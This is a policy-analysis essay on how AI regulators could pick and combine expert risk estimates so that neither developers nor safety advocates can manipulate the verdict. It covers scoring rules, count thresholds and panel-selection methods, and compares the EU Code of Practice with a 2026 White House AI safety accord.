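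The scheme fails if nobody can collect the expert's losses, which would be almost £100 million after a catastrophe. To an expert who knows that nobody will ever collect that debt, acceptance is worth nearly £100,000, even if they believe the risk is 0.4 per cent, while rejection is still worth nothing. The regulator's payment would then give every expert on the panel, including the honest ones, a financial reason to want the system accepted, just as the developer has.

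Once the rule is disclosed, a verdict-driven participant also knows exactly which number to change. The earlier proof that such a participant's estimate can't be both honest and useful still applies, whether the rule is disclosed or chosen at random. Lehmann makes a similar point about payment schemes in general, which usually assume that respondents don't care what the decision-maker does with their answers, so advisers who do care need different methods.

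### Predicting other people's forecasts

Forecasters can be scored against other people's forecasts, which are available long before a catastrophe could settle the question. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose recruiting forecasters with good track records, dividing them into two independent groups, asking each person to predict the other group's median, and awarding bigger prizes for closer predictions. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) recommends the method for existential risk, where feedback is slow and good substitutes for the final outcome are hard to find.

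The method depends on forecasters expecting one another to look for the truth. In an example from Karger and colleagues, three people estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century, and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after careful modelling. In each case, nobody gains by being the only one to change their answer. But if two of them know that the third always models carefully, and everyone expects careful modelling to lead to the same answer, those two must also model carefully to win.

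Karger and colleagues tested the idea in a randomised trial. People who tried to predict other forecasters were as accurate as people scored on the real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than people with no incentive to be accurate. Lehmann points out that the trial's design differed from the proposal. Participants in the reciprocal-scoring group predicted the forecasts of a separate team of superforecasters, whom they may have regarded as a good guide to the truth, rather than one another's. The trial is therefore good evidence that people try harder when they have to match a respected group, but weaker evidence about two groups that can only try to match each other.

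The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 used reciprocal scoring for its questions about events after 2030. Forecasters gave their own probabilities and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. The reward depended on their predictions about these two groups, so it did not directly penalise forecasters for an unusual opinion or reward them for stating their own opinion honestly.

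Hadshar reports that the people who best predicted others' forecasts were less worried about AI. The median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088 per cent among the top fifth of superforecasters at this task, against 0.38 per cent among superforecasters overall. Among domain experts, it was 0.24 per cent for the top fifth and 3 per cent overall.

If a regulator gave more weight to people with high reciprocal scores, the combined estimate would therefore fall, which would help the developer. Hadshar says this could be justified if those people are also better at long-range forecasting, but nobody yet knows whether they are. The top fifth of experts was only five people. Superforecasters outscored experts mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. They were no better than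 experts at predicting experts' answers.

The main objection to reciprocal scoring is that it rewards conformity. Lehmann describes a related game in which two players label a picture and win if their labels match. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. Similarly, suppose the seventh expert has found a fault that justifies an estimate of 0.4 per cent, but expects the other group's median to be 0.02 per cent. The expert will score best by reporting 0.02 per cent and not mentioning the fault.

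Karger and colleagues admit that their method is "not knave-proof". To address this problem, they recommend large teams whose members share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding the same evidence, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5 per cent. But if each has a 1 per cent chance, which may be too high when the evidence is in a developer's internal test results, the chance that they all miss it rises to 61 per cent. The remedy works for facts that many people could find, but much less well for evidence that only one person is likely to find.

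An advocate could also exploit the method by influencing who joins the other group. If forecasters expect that group to be alarmed, they will raise their own reports to match.

### Weighting experts by their record

Another substitute is to test experts on questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well. The best-known method of this kind is the *classical model*, which Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) explains that each expert answers a set of *seed questions* from their own field, usually about ten. The analyst knows the answers or will soon learn them, but the expert does not. For each quantity, the expert gives three values, which the truth should fall below with probabilities of 5, 50 and 95 per cent. These values divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should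 contain the truth 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the time.

*Calibration* measures how well the results fit those percentages. If *sᵢ* is the share of true answers that fall in interval *i*, *pᵢ* is the share that should, and *N* is the number of questions, the analyst calculates

2*N* Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ*/*pᵢ*).

The calibration score is the probability that an expert whose stated probabilities were right would, by chance, show a mismatch at least as large as the one observed. If the true answers to ten questions fall into an expert's four intervals in the pattern 1, 4, 5, 0, which is close to the expected pattern, the score is 0.68. An overconfident expert whose pattern is 3, 2, 2, 3 scores about 0.002, because the truth fell outside the expert's 90 per cent range six times out of ten.

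*Information* measures how narrow an expert's ranges are compared with a standard spread-out distribution. Without it, an expert could score well by giving uselessly wide ranges. The expert's weight is calibration multiplied by information, or zero if calibration falls below a cut-off. Information scores within a panel usually differ by less than a factor of three, while calibration scores can differ by several orders of magnitude, so calibration largely determines the weights. Over a long series of seed questions, experts maximize their expected weight only by stating their true beliefs.

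The evidence that weighting experts by their performance improves forecasts is fairly strong. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, compares it with equal weighting in 58 studies. Performance weights gave a better combined score in 53 of them, although this comparison used the same questions to set the weights and to judge the result. A stricter test, cross-validation, sets the weights on some of the seed questions and judges the result on the rest. If the two methods were equally good, a difference as large as the one found would occur by chance less than one time in five million. Cooke also shuffled answers among the experts on each panel and found that luck might explain the differences between them in a fifth to a quarter of the studies.

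But all these tests compare seed questions with other seed questions. The true values of the quantities the decision-maker wants to know seldom become available in time to check the estimates. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, see no reason to think skill at one type of task carries over to another, so they say seed questions must be representative of the real ones. They also report that analysts have rarely applied the classical model to event probabilities, which an AI panel would have to estimate.

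Even a test question that sounds relevant can be a poor measure of how well experts will answer the real question. In a study of space debris, for example, analysts wanted to forecast the amount of debris over the next ten years, so they tested experts on how many tracked fragments had entered orbit in each year from 1961 to 1986. The experts did not know the yearly figures and assumed steady growth, but the true numbers varied almost at random.

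For AI, an analyst could ask about next year's benchmark scores or the number of reported security incidents, but these are much less closely linked to a catastrophe than past debris is to future debris. Ten questions also reveal only large differences between experts, according to Cooke. They test 5 per cent tails, not risks of 0.1 per cent. Cooke and Goossens say analysts should not use the method if they can't find suitable seed questions.

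Both sides could exploit the classical model. The scoring encourages honesty on the seed questions, but nothing penalises a false answer about the catastrophe. An advocate or a developer's ally could earn a large weight by answering the seed questions honestly and then lie about the catastrophe. One version of the model makes this easier by calculating a separate weight for each question, which rises when the expert gives a narrower range. An expert could therefore gain influence over the catastrophe estimate by pretending to be more certain. A developer could also press for seed questions about its own products, which its staff would answer better than outsiders.

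An honest dissenter could lose all influence, because the classical model often gives weight to only one or two experts. In 15 of the 45 panels that Cooke and Goossens review, one expert received all the weight. If the analyst keeps two of the seven experts on the example panel, and skill on the seed questions is unrelated to who found the fault, the expert who found it has a 71 per cent chance of receiving no weight. Cooke and Goossens tell clients that zero weight does not mean zero value, because other experts have already contributed the same knowledge, but this cannot be true of a fault that only one expert has noticed.

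## Which admission procedures resist both moves?

Scoring and test questions cannot make every expert honest, and they may silence a dissenter who is right. A regulator should therefore expect to receive some false estimates and lose some honest ones, and should judge a rule by how many of each it can withstand before it gives the wrong verdict.

Suppose the regulator uses the *k*-th highest rule, rejecting a system if at least *k* admitted estimates exceed the tolerance limit. Advocates can insert up to *a* estimates, and developers can remove up to *d*. Honest experts also make mistakes, so let *m*₀ be the number who put the risk above the limit when the system should pass, and *m*₁ the number who do so when it should fail.

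If the system should pass, the worst case is that advocates insert *a* high estimates and developers remove none, which makes the count *m*₀ + *a*. The system passes only if this count is less than *k*, so *k* must be at least *m*₀ + *a* + 1.

If the system should fail, the worst case is that developers remove *d* high estimates and advocates insert none. The count is then *m*₁ − *d*, and the system fails only if *k* is no greater than that. A safe *k* must therefore satisfy

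*m*₀ + *a* + 1 ≤ *k* ≤ *m*₁ − *d*,

and one exists only if *m*₁ − *m*₀ is at least *a* + *d* + 1. In other words, a dangerous system has to alarm more honest experts than a safe one does, and the difference must be larger than the number of estimates the two sides can add and remove between them.

For example, suppose a safe system alarms one honest expert and a dangerous one alarms seven, and each side can change two estimates. Then *k* must be 4 or 5. If each side could change three, *k* would need to be at least 5 and at most 4, so no value would work. The table shows how many changed estimates each *k* can withstand when *m*₀ is 1 and *m*₁ is 7.

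| *k* | Insertions withstood | Removals withstood |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (worst-case rule) | Fails even with none | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 7 | 5 | 0 |

Raising *k* by one protects against one more insertion and one fewer removal. The worst-case rule withstands removal best, because a developer would have to remove all seven alarmed experts. But a single insertion defeats it. It also rejects the safe system here without any manipulation, because one honest expert is alarmed by mistake.

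The same test applies to panel members who misreport their estimates. An advocate who would submit 0.11 per cent whatever they believed counts towards *a*, and a developer's ally who would hide a high estimate counts towards *d*.

A larger panel helps if the number of manipulated estimates stays the same. Suppose each honest expert's estimate has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding the limit when the system should pass and a 50 per cent chance when it should fail, and each side can change two estimates. With 20 honest experts and *k* = 5, a safe system fails up to 7.5 per cent of the time and a dangerous one passes up to 5.8 per cent of the time. With 40 honest experts and *k* = 9, both error rates fall below 0.5 per cent. These figures assume that experts make independent mistakes. Real panels would do less well because people who read the same research tend to make the same mistakes.

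The regulator also has to estimate *m*₀ and *m*₁. It could ask the panel about older systems with long safety records to see how many members object, and about a test system with a deliberate flaw to see how many notice. Neither case would closely match a new system, but using these estimates to choose *k* would be better than guessing.

### Why a share is easier to manipulate than a count

If a regulator rejects a system when a certain share of the panel puts the risk above the limit, a developer can dilute that share without removing anyone. If the threshold is 30 per cent and four of twelve experts put the risk above the limit, the share is 33 per cent and the system fails. If the developer then gets two reassuring experts added, the share falls to four out of fourteen, or 29 per cent, and the system passes. With a fixed count of *k* = 4, the system would still fail.

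In general, if *h* of *n* experts exceed the limit and the threshold is a share *s*, the developer needs more than *h*/*s* − *n* extra low estimates to stay below the threshold. Advocates can do the reverse by discrediting reassuring experts. If three of twelve experts exceed the limit, the share is 25 per cent, but if two of the other nine leave, it rises to 30 per cent and meets the threshold. A share therefore lets each side gain by adding or removing experts. The median has the same weakness, because whether it exceeds the limit depends on how the number of estimates above the limit compares with half the panel.

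A fixed count has a different weakness, because a larger panel is more likely to reach it even when the system is safe. If a safe system alarms one honest expert in 12, a panel of 12 will include about one such expert, but a panel of 48 will include about four, enough to reject the system when *k* is 4. An advocate could then get the system rejected just by having the panel enlarged. The regulator should therefore fix both *k* and the size of the panel before anyone knows who will sit on it.

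### What if one person submits several estimates?

Under a count rule, an advocate might submit several estimates under different names. A rule is *false-name-proof* if nobody can gain by doing this. *False-name-proof Mechanism Design without Money* (Todo, Iwasaki and Yokoo, 2011) studies this property for people with single-peaked preferences. The median is not false-name-proof. If three people want 1, 2 and 3, the median is 2, but the first can lower it to 1 by adding two false identities that also ask for 1. On the example panel, the expert who believes 0.08 per cent could raise the median from 0.02 to 0.08 per cent with four extra names, if the regulator uses the higher of the two middle estimates.

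Todo and colleagues identified all the false-name-proof rules that treat people alike and always give a result between the lowest and highest estimates. Each rule has a fixed number *α*. The result is *α* if it lies between the lowest and highest estimates, and otherwise the estimate closest to *α*.

For a safety verdict, these rules reduce to two. If *α* is above the tolerance limit, a single estimate over the limit is enough to reject the system, as under the worst-case rule. If *α* is at or below the limit, the system fails only when every estimate is over the limit.

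Fioravanti and Massó (2024), in *False-name-proof and strategy-proof voting rules under separable preferences*, found the same two thresholds in a different setting, where voters choose any number of items from a list and judge each on its own merits. If a rule can produce every possible selection and rewards neither lying nor repeat voting, an item needs either one vote or everyone's vote to be selected. Any *k* in between works only if the regulator checks identities, because otherwise, with *k* = 4 for example, one person with four convincing email addresses could block a system.

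A short proof in Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, helps to explain why. It applies to rules under which nobody can gain by casting the same vote twice, and nobody can lose by voting instead of staying at home. The person who casts the first vote must like the result without a duplicate at least as much as the result with one, or they would gain by voting twice. But if a second person with the same preferences casts the duplicate, that person must like the result with it at least as much as the result without it, or they would do better by staying at home. If neither of them ever ranks two different results equally, the two results must be the same, so ten experts who agree have no more effect than one.

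The worst-case rule is false-name-proof only because one estimate is already enough to block a system.

A regulator can easily check the identities of a dozen named experts. Real people who all rely on the same analysis, such as colleagues at one campaign group or one AI company, are harder to deal with. The regulator could count no more than one high estimate from each organisation, but would then undercount colleagues who had found separate faults. It could also make participation costly, a method that Bonifacio and Fioravanti mention for votes on how to run blockchains. An expert panel could apply this method by requiring each member to write a detailed case and defend it in person.

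### Should everyone be allowed in?

Open entry prevents a developer from having anyone excluded, but the alternatives require someone to decide who is qualified. In the *group identification* model, the members of a group decide this themselves. Each member states whether each person, including themselves, is qualified, and a rule turns those opinions into a list of who is qualified. *Manipulative Attacks and Group Identification* (2022) traces the model to Kasher and later work by Kasher and Rubinstein.

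*How hard is it to control a group?* (Yang and Dimitrov, 2016) examines *consent rules*, which have two thresholds, *s* and *t*. People who consider themselves qualified get in if at least *s* people agree, and people who consider themselves unqualified stay out if at least *t* people agree. Both counts include the person being judged. The table shows whether an outsider could ever get a chosen person in by adding or deleting other people.

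| Thresholds | By adding people? | By deleting people? |
|---|---|---|
| *s* = 1, *t* = 1 | No | No |
| *s* = 2 or more, *t* = 1 | Yes | No |
| *s* = 1, *t* = 2 or more | No | Yes |
| *s* = 2 or more, *t* = 2 or more | Yes | Yes |

People who apply to join a risk panel presumably consider themselves qualified, so *s* matters more than *t*. If *s* is 2 or more, an advocate can get an extreme expert admitted by bringing along people to vouch for that expert. A developer can keep an expert out by having supporters disqualified, since an expert with exactly *s* votes loses the seat when one supporter is disqualified.

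The only consent rule that resists both tactics is open entry, where *s* and *t* equal 1 and everyone decides for themselves whether to join. But open entry protects the list of members while exposing the verdict, because *a* becomes the number of people the advocates can persuade to turn up. If that number is unlimited, no value of *k* is safe.

Recruiting by referral has a similar weakness. One rule that Yang and Dimitrov study starts with the people whom everyone accepts, then keeps adding anyone whom an existing member accepts until nobody new qualifies. An advocate who gets in can admit a second, who can admit a third. If a single objector kept the first advocate out, removing that objector could let in the whole chain.

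Election researchers often study how hard it is to calculate whom to add or delete. Yang and Dimitrov prove that for some consent rules the problem is *NP-hard*, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. This gives an expert panel little protection. They also show that the calculation is manageable if the manipulator wants to get only a few people in, and under a count rule an advocate only has to subtract the current number of high estimates from *k* to find how many more are needed.

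### Experts who choose one another

Experts who choose a panel from among themselves may vote to improve their own chances. *Deterministic Impartial Selection with Weights* (2023) gives the example of authors who review competing papers and can gain by rating their rivals too low. Voting people out creates similar incentives. Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm (2025), in *Impartial Selection with Predictions*, note that an ancient Athenian who feared expulsion had a reason to vote against whoever seemed likely to be expelled. If an AI risk panel voted on which member to exclude, members who feared exclusion would have the same reason to vote against an unpopular dissenter.

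A selection rule is *impartial* if people's nominations cannot affect their own chance of selection. *Optimal Impartial Selection* (Fischer, 2013) describes a simple one that splits the group in two at random. The first half nominates people from the second, and the person with the most nominations wins. Nobody in the first half can win, so they gain nothing for themselves by voting dishonestly, but the best candidate might be among them. According to Cembrano and colleagues, the original analysis of impartial selection guaranteed a winner with, on average, at least a quarter as many nominations as the most popular person.

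A better method considers people one at a time in random order and counts only nominations from people already eliminated. This raises the guarantee to half, the best possible for a single seat. With many seats, impartial rules can get close to the result of an ordinary count.

Impartial rules need randomness to avoid serious errors. Cembrano, Fischer and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impartial Selection with Additive Guarantees via Iterated Deletion* that every impartial rule without randomness will, in some cases, select nobody or someone with no nominations, even though one person is nominated by everyone else.

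A regulator could also give the rule a list of the candidates it expects to be most popular. For a large panel, a method in the 2025 paper does almost as well as possible if the list is right and still secures about 63 per cent of the maximum number of nominations if the list is wrong, so a biased list could do only limited damage.

But impartial selection protects only against people who want a seat for themselves. Fischer assumes that they otherwise nominate whoever they think deserves to win, but an advocate, such as a developer's supporter, may want a seat for an ally. Suppose 20 experts each make one nomination. If six advocates all choose the same ally and the other 14 experts spread their nominations evenly over five other candidates, the ally wins because nobody else gets more than three.

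Citations from colleagues can also be a poor guide to an expert's value. Cooke, ElSaadany and Huang (2008), in *On the performance of social network and likelihood-based expert weighting schemes*, counted how often experts on panels about nuclear accidents cited one another. They then removed the uncited experts from four panels and checked how accurately the rest answered questions with known answers.

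On the seven-member panel on early health effects, one expert had no citations from the others but had the highest individual score for calibration and information combined. Removing that expert lowered the calibration score of the performance-weighted combination from 0.39 to 0.02. On two other panels, removing three uncited experts left the performance-weighted score unchanged. On the fourth, that score fell from 0.26 to 0.17, although an equally weighted average improved. Four panels are not much evidence, but they support the paper's conclusion that regulators should not nominate experts by citations.

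### Nominations and random draws

Suppose the regulator lets each side nominate two panel members and strike two others without giving a reason. The advocates' nominations then set *a* at 2, and the developer's strikes set *d* at 2. The developer's own nominees can't lower a count of high estimates. With these caps, the regulator sets *a* and *d* as limits instead of guessing them, although either side might still influence the remaining members.

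A partisan's estimate reveals little about the risk, but partisans can be good at finding evidence. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) considers a decision-maker who can favour either of two causes or keep the status quo, and who can base an investigator's pay only on the decision. If one investigator finds strong evidence for both causes, the decision-maker keeps the status quo, as they would if the investigator had found nothing. Pay based on the decision therefore cannot reward one investigator for searching thoroughly on both sides. If each cause has its own advocate, whose pay depends on winning, both advocates have a reason to search.

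Their argument supports using partisans to supply evidence, not to estimate probabilities. Using partisans this way also works poorly if only one side can see the evidence, so a regulator that relied on competing partisans would have to require the developer to share its test results.

Random selection makes it harder to place allies on the panel. Suppose the regulator fixes a pool of 200 experts before it knows which system it will assess, then draws 12 at random. An advocate would need about 17 allies in the pool to get an average of one onto the panel, and would still have only about a 7 per cent chance of getting more than two. Choosing the pool early also prevents a developer from shaping it around a known dissenter, although the pool may lack experts on new technology.

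A random draw has two serious drawbacks. A developer can still change the whole pool by lobbying for an entry test that dissenters are likely to fail. If only one of the 200 experts has found a fault, that person has a 6 per cent chance of a place on the panel. Random selection protects an honest majority much better than it protects a lone expert who has found a fault, so a regulator that uses it needs another way to hear from people outside the panel.

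### Admitting arguments instead of people

The regulator could let anyone submit an argument and leave the estimates to the panel. If ten people submit the same argument, the panel needs to assess it only once, so false identities achieve little. Discrediting the person who found a fault also achieves less, because someone else can present the same evidence.

But whoever judges the arguments may also want a particular verdict, and whoever writes the admission questions has influence too. *Complexity Results for Manipulation, Bribery and Control of the Kemeny Procedure* (2016) studies how a manipulator can change a group's judgements by adding or deleting the issues it considers. If admission requires competence and adequate evidence, a developer could ask for a third requirement, such as recent publications, and an advocate could ask the regulator to drop one. Fixing the requirements before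 anyone submits an argument would prevent either side from designing them around a particular person.

An advocate could also submit hundreds of weak arguments and use up the panel's time. A limit on length and a quick first review would help, though a hurried reviewer might miss a good argument among the weak ones.

Nuclear regulators have integrators weigh the arguments. NRC's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024) adapts this approach to subjects other than earthquakes and keeps the documentation and independent review that earthquake studies require. Coles, Baweja and Jefferson (2024) explain in *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application* that experts should speak for themselves rather than their employers, disclose possible conflicts of interest, and have the same information.

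These safeguards would make it harder for either side to win just by submitting or removing a number, but they cost money. Coles and colleagues followed the guidance in a small study of how to estimate the time nuclear plant operators need to respond to an event. Four NRC experts and two industry experts attended a two-and-a-half-hour workshop. An NRC manager sent the invitations, and there was no money for the independent review. Nothing suggests this distorted the results, but on a contested AI decision, a regulator that picked the experts and skipped the review would be easy to pressure.

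The guidance also has a different aim from the worst-case rule. It is meant to represent the range of views in a technical community, "not to create new knowledge". If an expert has just found a fault that nobody else has considered, integrators could follow the guidance faithfully and still give the discovery little weight, unless the expert has time to persuade others.

### Separating the scenario from its probability

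A regulator could also bar the people who imagine catastrophes from estimating their likelihood. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one group write detailed scenarios of AI disasters while insurance underwriters estimate their probability and cost. A government agency, an insurer or a nonprofit would publish the scenarios and estimates, then repeat the process with new scenarios.

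Their model comes from a US terrorism insurance programme. In one of its scenarios, insurers estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium-137 from a particular street corner in Atlanta. The detail gives them something definite to assess. For AI, detailed scenarios could also reveal dangers that experts would miss if a regulator asked only for one overall probability.

Separating the scenario writers from the underwriters who assign probabilities limits what an advocate can achieve with a frightening story, because sceptical underwriters can give it a very low probability. Carpenter and colleagues consider a limit on expected losses, above which a regulator would ban or delay an AI system. If the underwriters are as alarmed as the writers, one exaggerated scenario could still push the total over that limit, especially in early rounds.

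This protection depends on the underwriters' judgement. The model assumes that they make smaller errors about the frequency of larger calamities, which is optimistic because nobody has experience of the largest ones. The terrorism exercise is only partial evidence that the method works, since insurers mainly estimate how much a given attack would cost them, not how likely it is. A developer could also try to influence the choice of underwriters. If the regulator adds up the probabilities of many scenarios, an advocate could gain by submitting several versions of the same one.

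### Do disputes over admission need to be settled first?

A regulator can often reach a verdict without deciding whether to admit a disputed expert. It can publish the result with and without the contested estimates, as analysts did with Expert 5 in the earthquake studies. Under a count rule, the system fails if at least *k* uncontested estimates exceed the limit, and passes if fewer than *k* exceed it even with the contested estimates included. Otherwise, the verdict depends on which contested estimates the regulator admits.

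Suppose *k* is 4, six estimates exceed the limit, and the developer contests two of them. The other four are enough for rejection, so the regulator doesn't have to wait months for an inquiry into anyone's conduct. If only five exceed the limit and the developer contests two, the regulator has to rule on the objections, but everyone can see that the rulings will decide the verdict.

Publishing both results does not settle which one to follow. A developer could also contest every high estimate, which is another reason to cap objections or require evidence for them.

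### Comparing the procedures

| Procedure | How an advocate could exploit it | How a developer could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Open entry | Bring *k* supporters; cheap | Dilute a share with allies; cheap, but useless against a count |
| Seats for each side | Fill its quota with extreme experts; free, but capped | Strike out dissenters; free, but capped |
| Random draw from a fixed pool | Get many allies into the pool in advance; expensive | Lobby for a narrower pool; moderate cost |
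| Experts choosing experts | Organise a bloc of voters; moderate cost | Organise a bloc against unpopular dissenters; moderate cost |
| Entry by past accuracy | Pass the test, then exaggerate; slow | Influence the test questions; moderate cost |
| Accountable integrator | Influence the appointment; costly if reviewers are independent | The same |
| Open submission of arguments | Submit many weak arguments; cheap, but wins only time | Withhold evidence; cheap unless disclosure is compulsory |
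| Separate scenarios and estimates | Write many overlapping scenarios; cheap | Influence the choice of underwriters; moderate cost |
| Results with and without contested estimates | Little to gain | Contest every high estimate; cheap, but visible |

The costs in the table are judgements, since nobody has measured them for AI decisions. No single procedure resists both moves, but some cover each other's weaknesses. A random draw makes it hard to place allies on the panel, and open submission of arguments lets experts outside the panel report a fault. A fixed panel size, checked identities and capped strikes make it possible to choose a *k* that withstands a known amount of manipulation. Publishing the result with and without contested estimates leaves the regulator fewer disputes to settle.

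This combination is a reasonable design, but no regulator is known to have tested it. It would fail if one side controlled the regulator, because the regulator chooses the pool, the limit and *k*.

### Doesn't any *k* above 1 abandon the worst-case principle?

A defender of the worst-case rule can object that with *k* = 4, one expert who is right when everyone else is wrong can no longer block a dangerous system.

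The objection is correct about counting. If only one honest expert notices a fault, *m*₁ is one more than *m*₀, and the test cannot tolerate any manipulation. No choice of *k* can both guarantee that a lone discoverer's estimate counts and withstand a single false estimate.

A lone expert could still persuade others. Suppose one expert on a panel of twelve has found a fault, nobody else's estimate exceeds the limit at first, and *k* is 4. If the evidence has an independent 50 per cent chance of convincing each of the other eleven, at least three will join the expert about 97 per cent of the time. If the chance is only 10 per cent, this happens about 9 per cent of the time. A higher *k* therefore suppresses few valid warnings when experts can demonstrate a fault to one another, but many when the fault is hard to explain or the developer withholds the evidence.

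A regulator could lessen that problem by letting a single high estimate pause a decision without settling it. The expert would have to describe the suspected fault, and the developer would have to let independent evaluators test for it. If the evaluators could reproduce the fault, the panel would submit new estimates. An advocate who raised a false alarm would gain only a delay, and a developer could not get a reproducible fault dismissed by discrediting the person who reported it.

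A pause to investigate a disputed risk estimate may be worthwhile. Suppose the true risk is either 0.08 per cent or 0.4 per cent, as in the dispute over the seventh expert on the example panel. Assume the same losses as before and a benefit *B* from one year's use. Delaying the lower-risk system by a month forgoes about 0.017*B* in expected net benefit, while accepting the higher-risk system brings an expected net loss of about 3*B*. If a month is long enough to find out which figure is right, a pause is worthwhile when the chance that the seventh expert is right exceeds about 0.6 per cent. A pause is less useful if investigators are unlikely to find the answer, or if a less careful rival would use the time to get ahead. The regulator would also have to allow only one pause for each suspected fault, or advocates could delay a system indefinitely.

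A pause does not help an expert who has good reasons for a high estimate but cannot point to a fault that anyone can test. For example, an expert might argue that a system's safety tests are too weak to rule out hidden dangers. Such an argument would still matter under the maxmin theory behind the worst-case rule, but the theory uses the decision-maker's own set of probabilities. A regulator could follow the theory by deciding which arguments it cannot dismiss and taking the highest risk they support, even if only one expert had made them, without having to accept every number that experts submitted.

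That approach keeps the worst-case principle and gives up the automatic rule. Advocates would have to make a plausible case, and developers would have to answer it. But the verdict would depend on the regulator's judgement of what is plausible.

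## How exposed are AI oversight arrangements to either move?

Developers rather than regulators currently decide, for the most part, which AI risks are acceptable. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) applies to companies that choose to sign it. Six American companies signed a separate White House accord on 29 September 2026, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes a much stricter rule that would halt development if the forecast of disaster were high enough.

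| | EU code | White House accord | Abaluck's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who submits a risk estimate? | The developer, after outside evaluators have tested the model | Nobody has to; auditors check safety controls | AI forecasting models |
| Who can leave one out? | The developer, which chooses the evaluators | The company, which hires the auditor | The agency that chooses the forecasting models |
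| How do the estimates become one result? | The developer decides | A board committee receives reports | By a formula fixed in advance but not yet chosen |
| Does the result bind? | Yes, but the developer decides what is acceptable | No | Yes, through a compulsory pause |

### The EU code

The code's safety chapter is one way for companies that offer the most advanced models to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. The chairs who led the drafting call it a voluntary tool in a statement on *AI Act Documents*.

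A company that signs must estimate the probability and severity of each large-scale risk it identifies. Consulting a panel of experts is optional, and the company may give its estimate in words instead of numbers. On the example panel, a developer could describe both 0.08 and 0.4 per cent as "unlikely", which would hide the disagreement that decided the verdict.

The developer then judges whether the risk is acceptable. It sorts each main risk into tiers according to what the model can do, and may also consider risk estimates. It must leave a safety margin for errors in its own assessment, but the code does not fix its size. With a limit of 0.1 per cent and a fivefold margin, for example, a developer would accept an estimate of at most 0.02 per cent. On the example panel, the higher of the two middle estimates would just pass, while the upper bound of 0.08 would fail. The developer could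 therefore determine the verdict by choosing which expert to rely on.

If the developer finds a risk unacceptable, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary until it has reduced the risk. The EU's AI Office receives a full report on the model by the time of release, or up to 15 business days later if the Office has an interim report and believes the developer is acting in good faith. The Office might therefore learn of a judgement it disagrees with only after the public has started using the model.

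Outside evaluators make alarming findings harder for a developer to ignore. According to the encyclopaedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer must have independent evaluators test its model unless the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or the developer cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. The developer must justify its choice of evaluator, or the lack of one, to the AI Office. It must also supply any available evaluator reports, as far as confidentiality allows, and explain how, if at all, the evaluators' input affected its decision. A developer can still overrule an alarming report, but it would find it hard to conceal one without breaking the code.

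After release, the developer must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safety measures. It publishes the criteria for choosing them and may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules on matters such as user data and disclosure. It generally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These provisions protect evaluators once they have access, but the developer still has considerable power over who gets it.

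An advocate has less influence. When a developer lists the risks from its model, it has to consider relevant information from the AI Office and a scientific panel of independent experts. An advocate who persuaded either body could get a risk onto the list, but the developer would still estimate its probability.

The code's design therefore leaves the process more open to manipulation by developers than by advocates. This is not evidence that any developer has picked a lenient evaluator or suppressed a high estimate.

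### What happens when employees disagree?

The code asks developers to promote a "healthy risk culture". Its examples include staff being able to challenge decisions about risk, staff saying in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, and managers acting on internal reports. Developers can comply with a related provision by putting a senior manager with no responsibility for research or products in charge of monitoring risk. Such a manager would have less to lose from an estimate that delayed a release.

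Another example of a healthy culture is that the company does not punish people who publish information about large-scale risks or give it to the authorities, if they have reasonable grounds to believe it. The wording does not mention private conversations with an outside evaluator. That could matter in a dispute like the one at OpenAI, where a dismissed researcher said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR.

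The code forbids retaliation outright against evaluators with access after release, but it lists protection for employees only as one of several possible signs of a healthy culture. EU whistleblower law also covers employees, independently of the code.

None of these examples requires a developer to tell the AI Office that an employee's estimate was higher than the official one. A company could tolerate dissent, protect the dissenter's job and still submit only the lower figure. The AI Office could close that gap by asking for every estimate the developer considered and why it rejected any of them. Employees might then need anonymity, because a small safety team could easily guess who submitted the highest number.

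### The White House accord

The six signatories are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI. They promised to set up controls that monitor their models during training and use, create an internal team to check the controls, and have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work. A committee of each company's board will receive reports from all three and ensure that the company fixes any problems they identify.

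On 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. They also agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

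An auditor could therefore start work a month before the standards exist. That gives the auditor a chance to improve them, but it also lets a company adjust its standards once it knows what the auditor is likely to criticise.

The accord, as Mascellino describes it, does not require anyone to estimate the probability of catastrophe, so an advocate has no number to inflate. An auditor's findings are also easier to check than an estimate. If an auditor reports that a control fails to stop a model from reaching the internet, the company can repeat the test.

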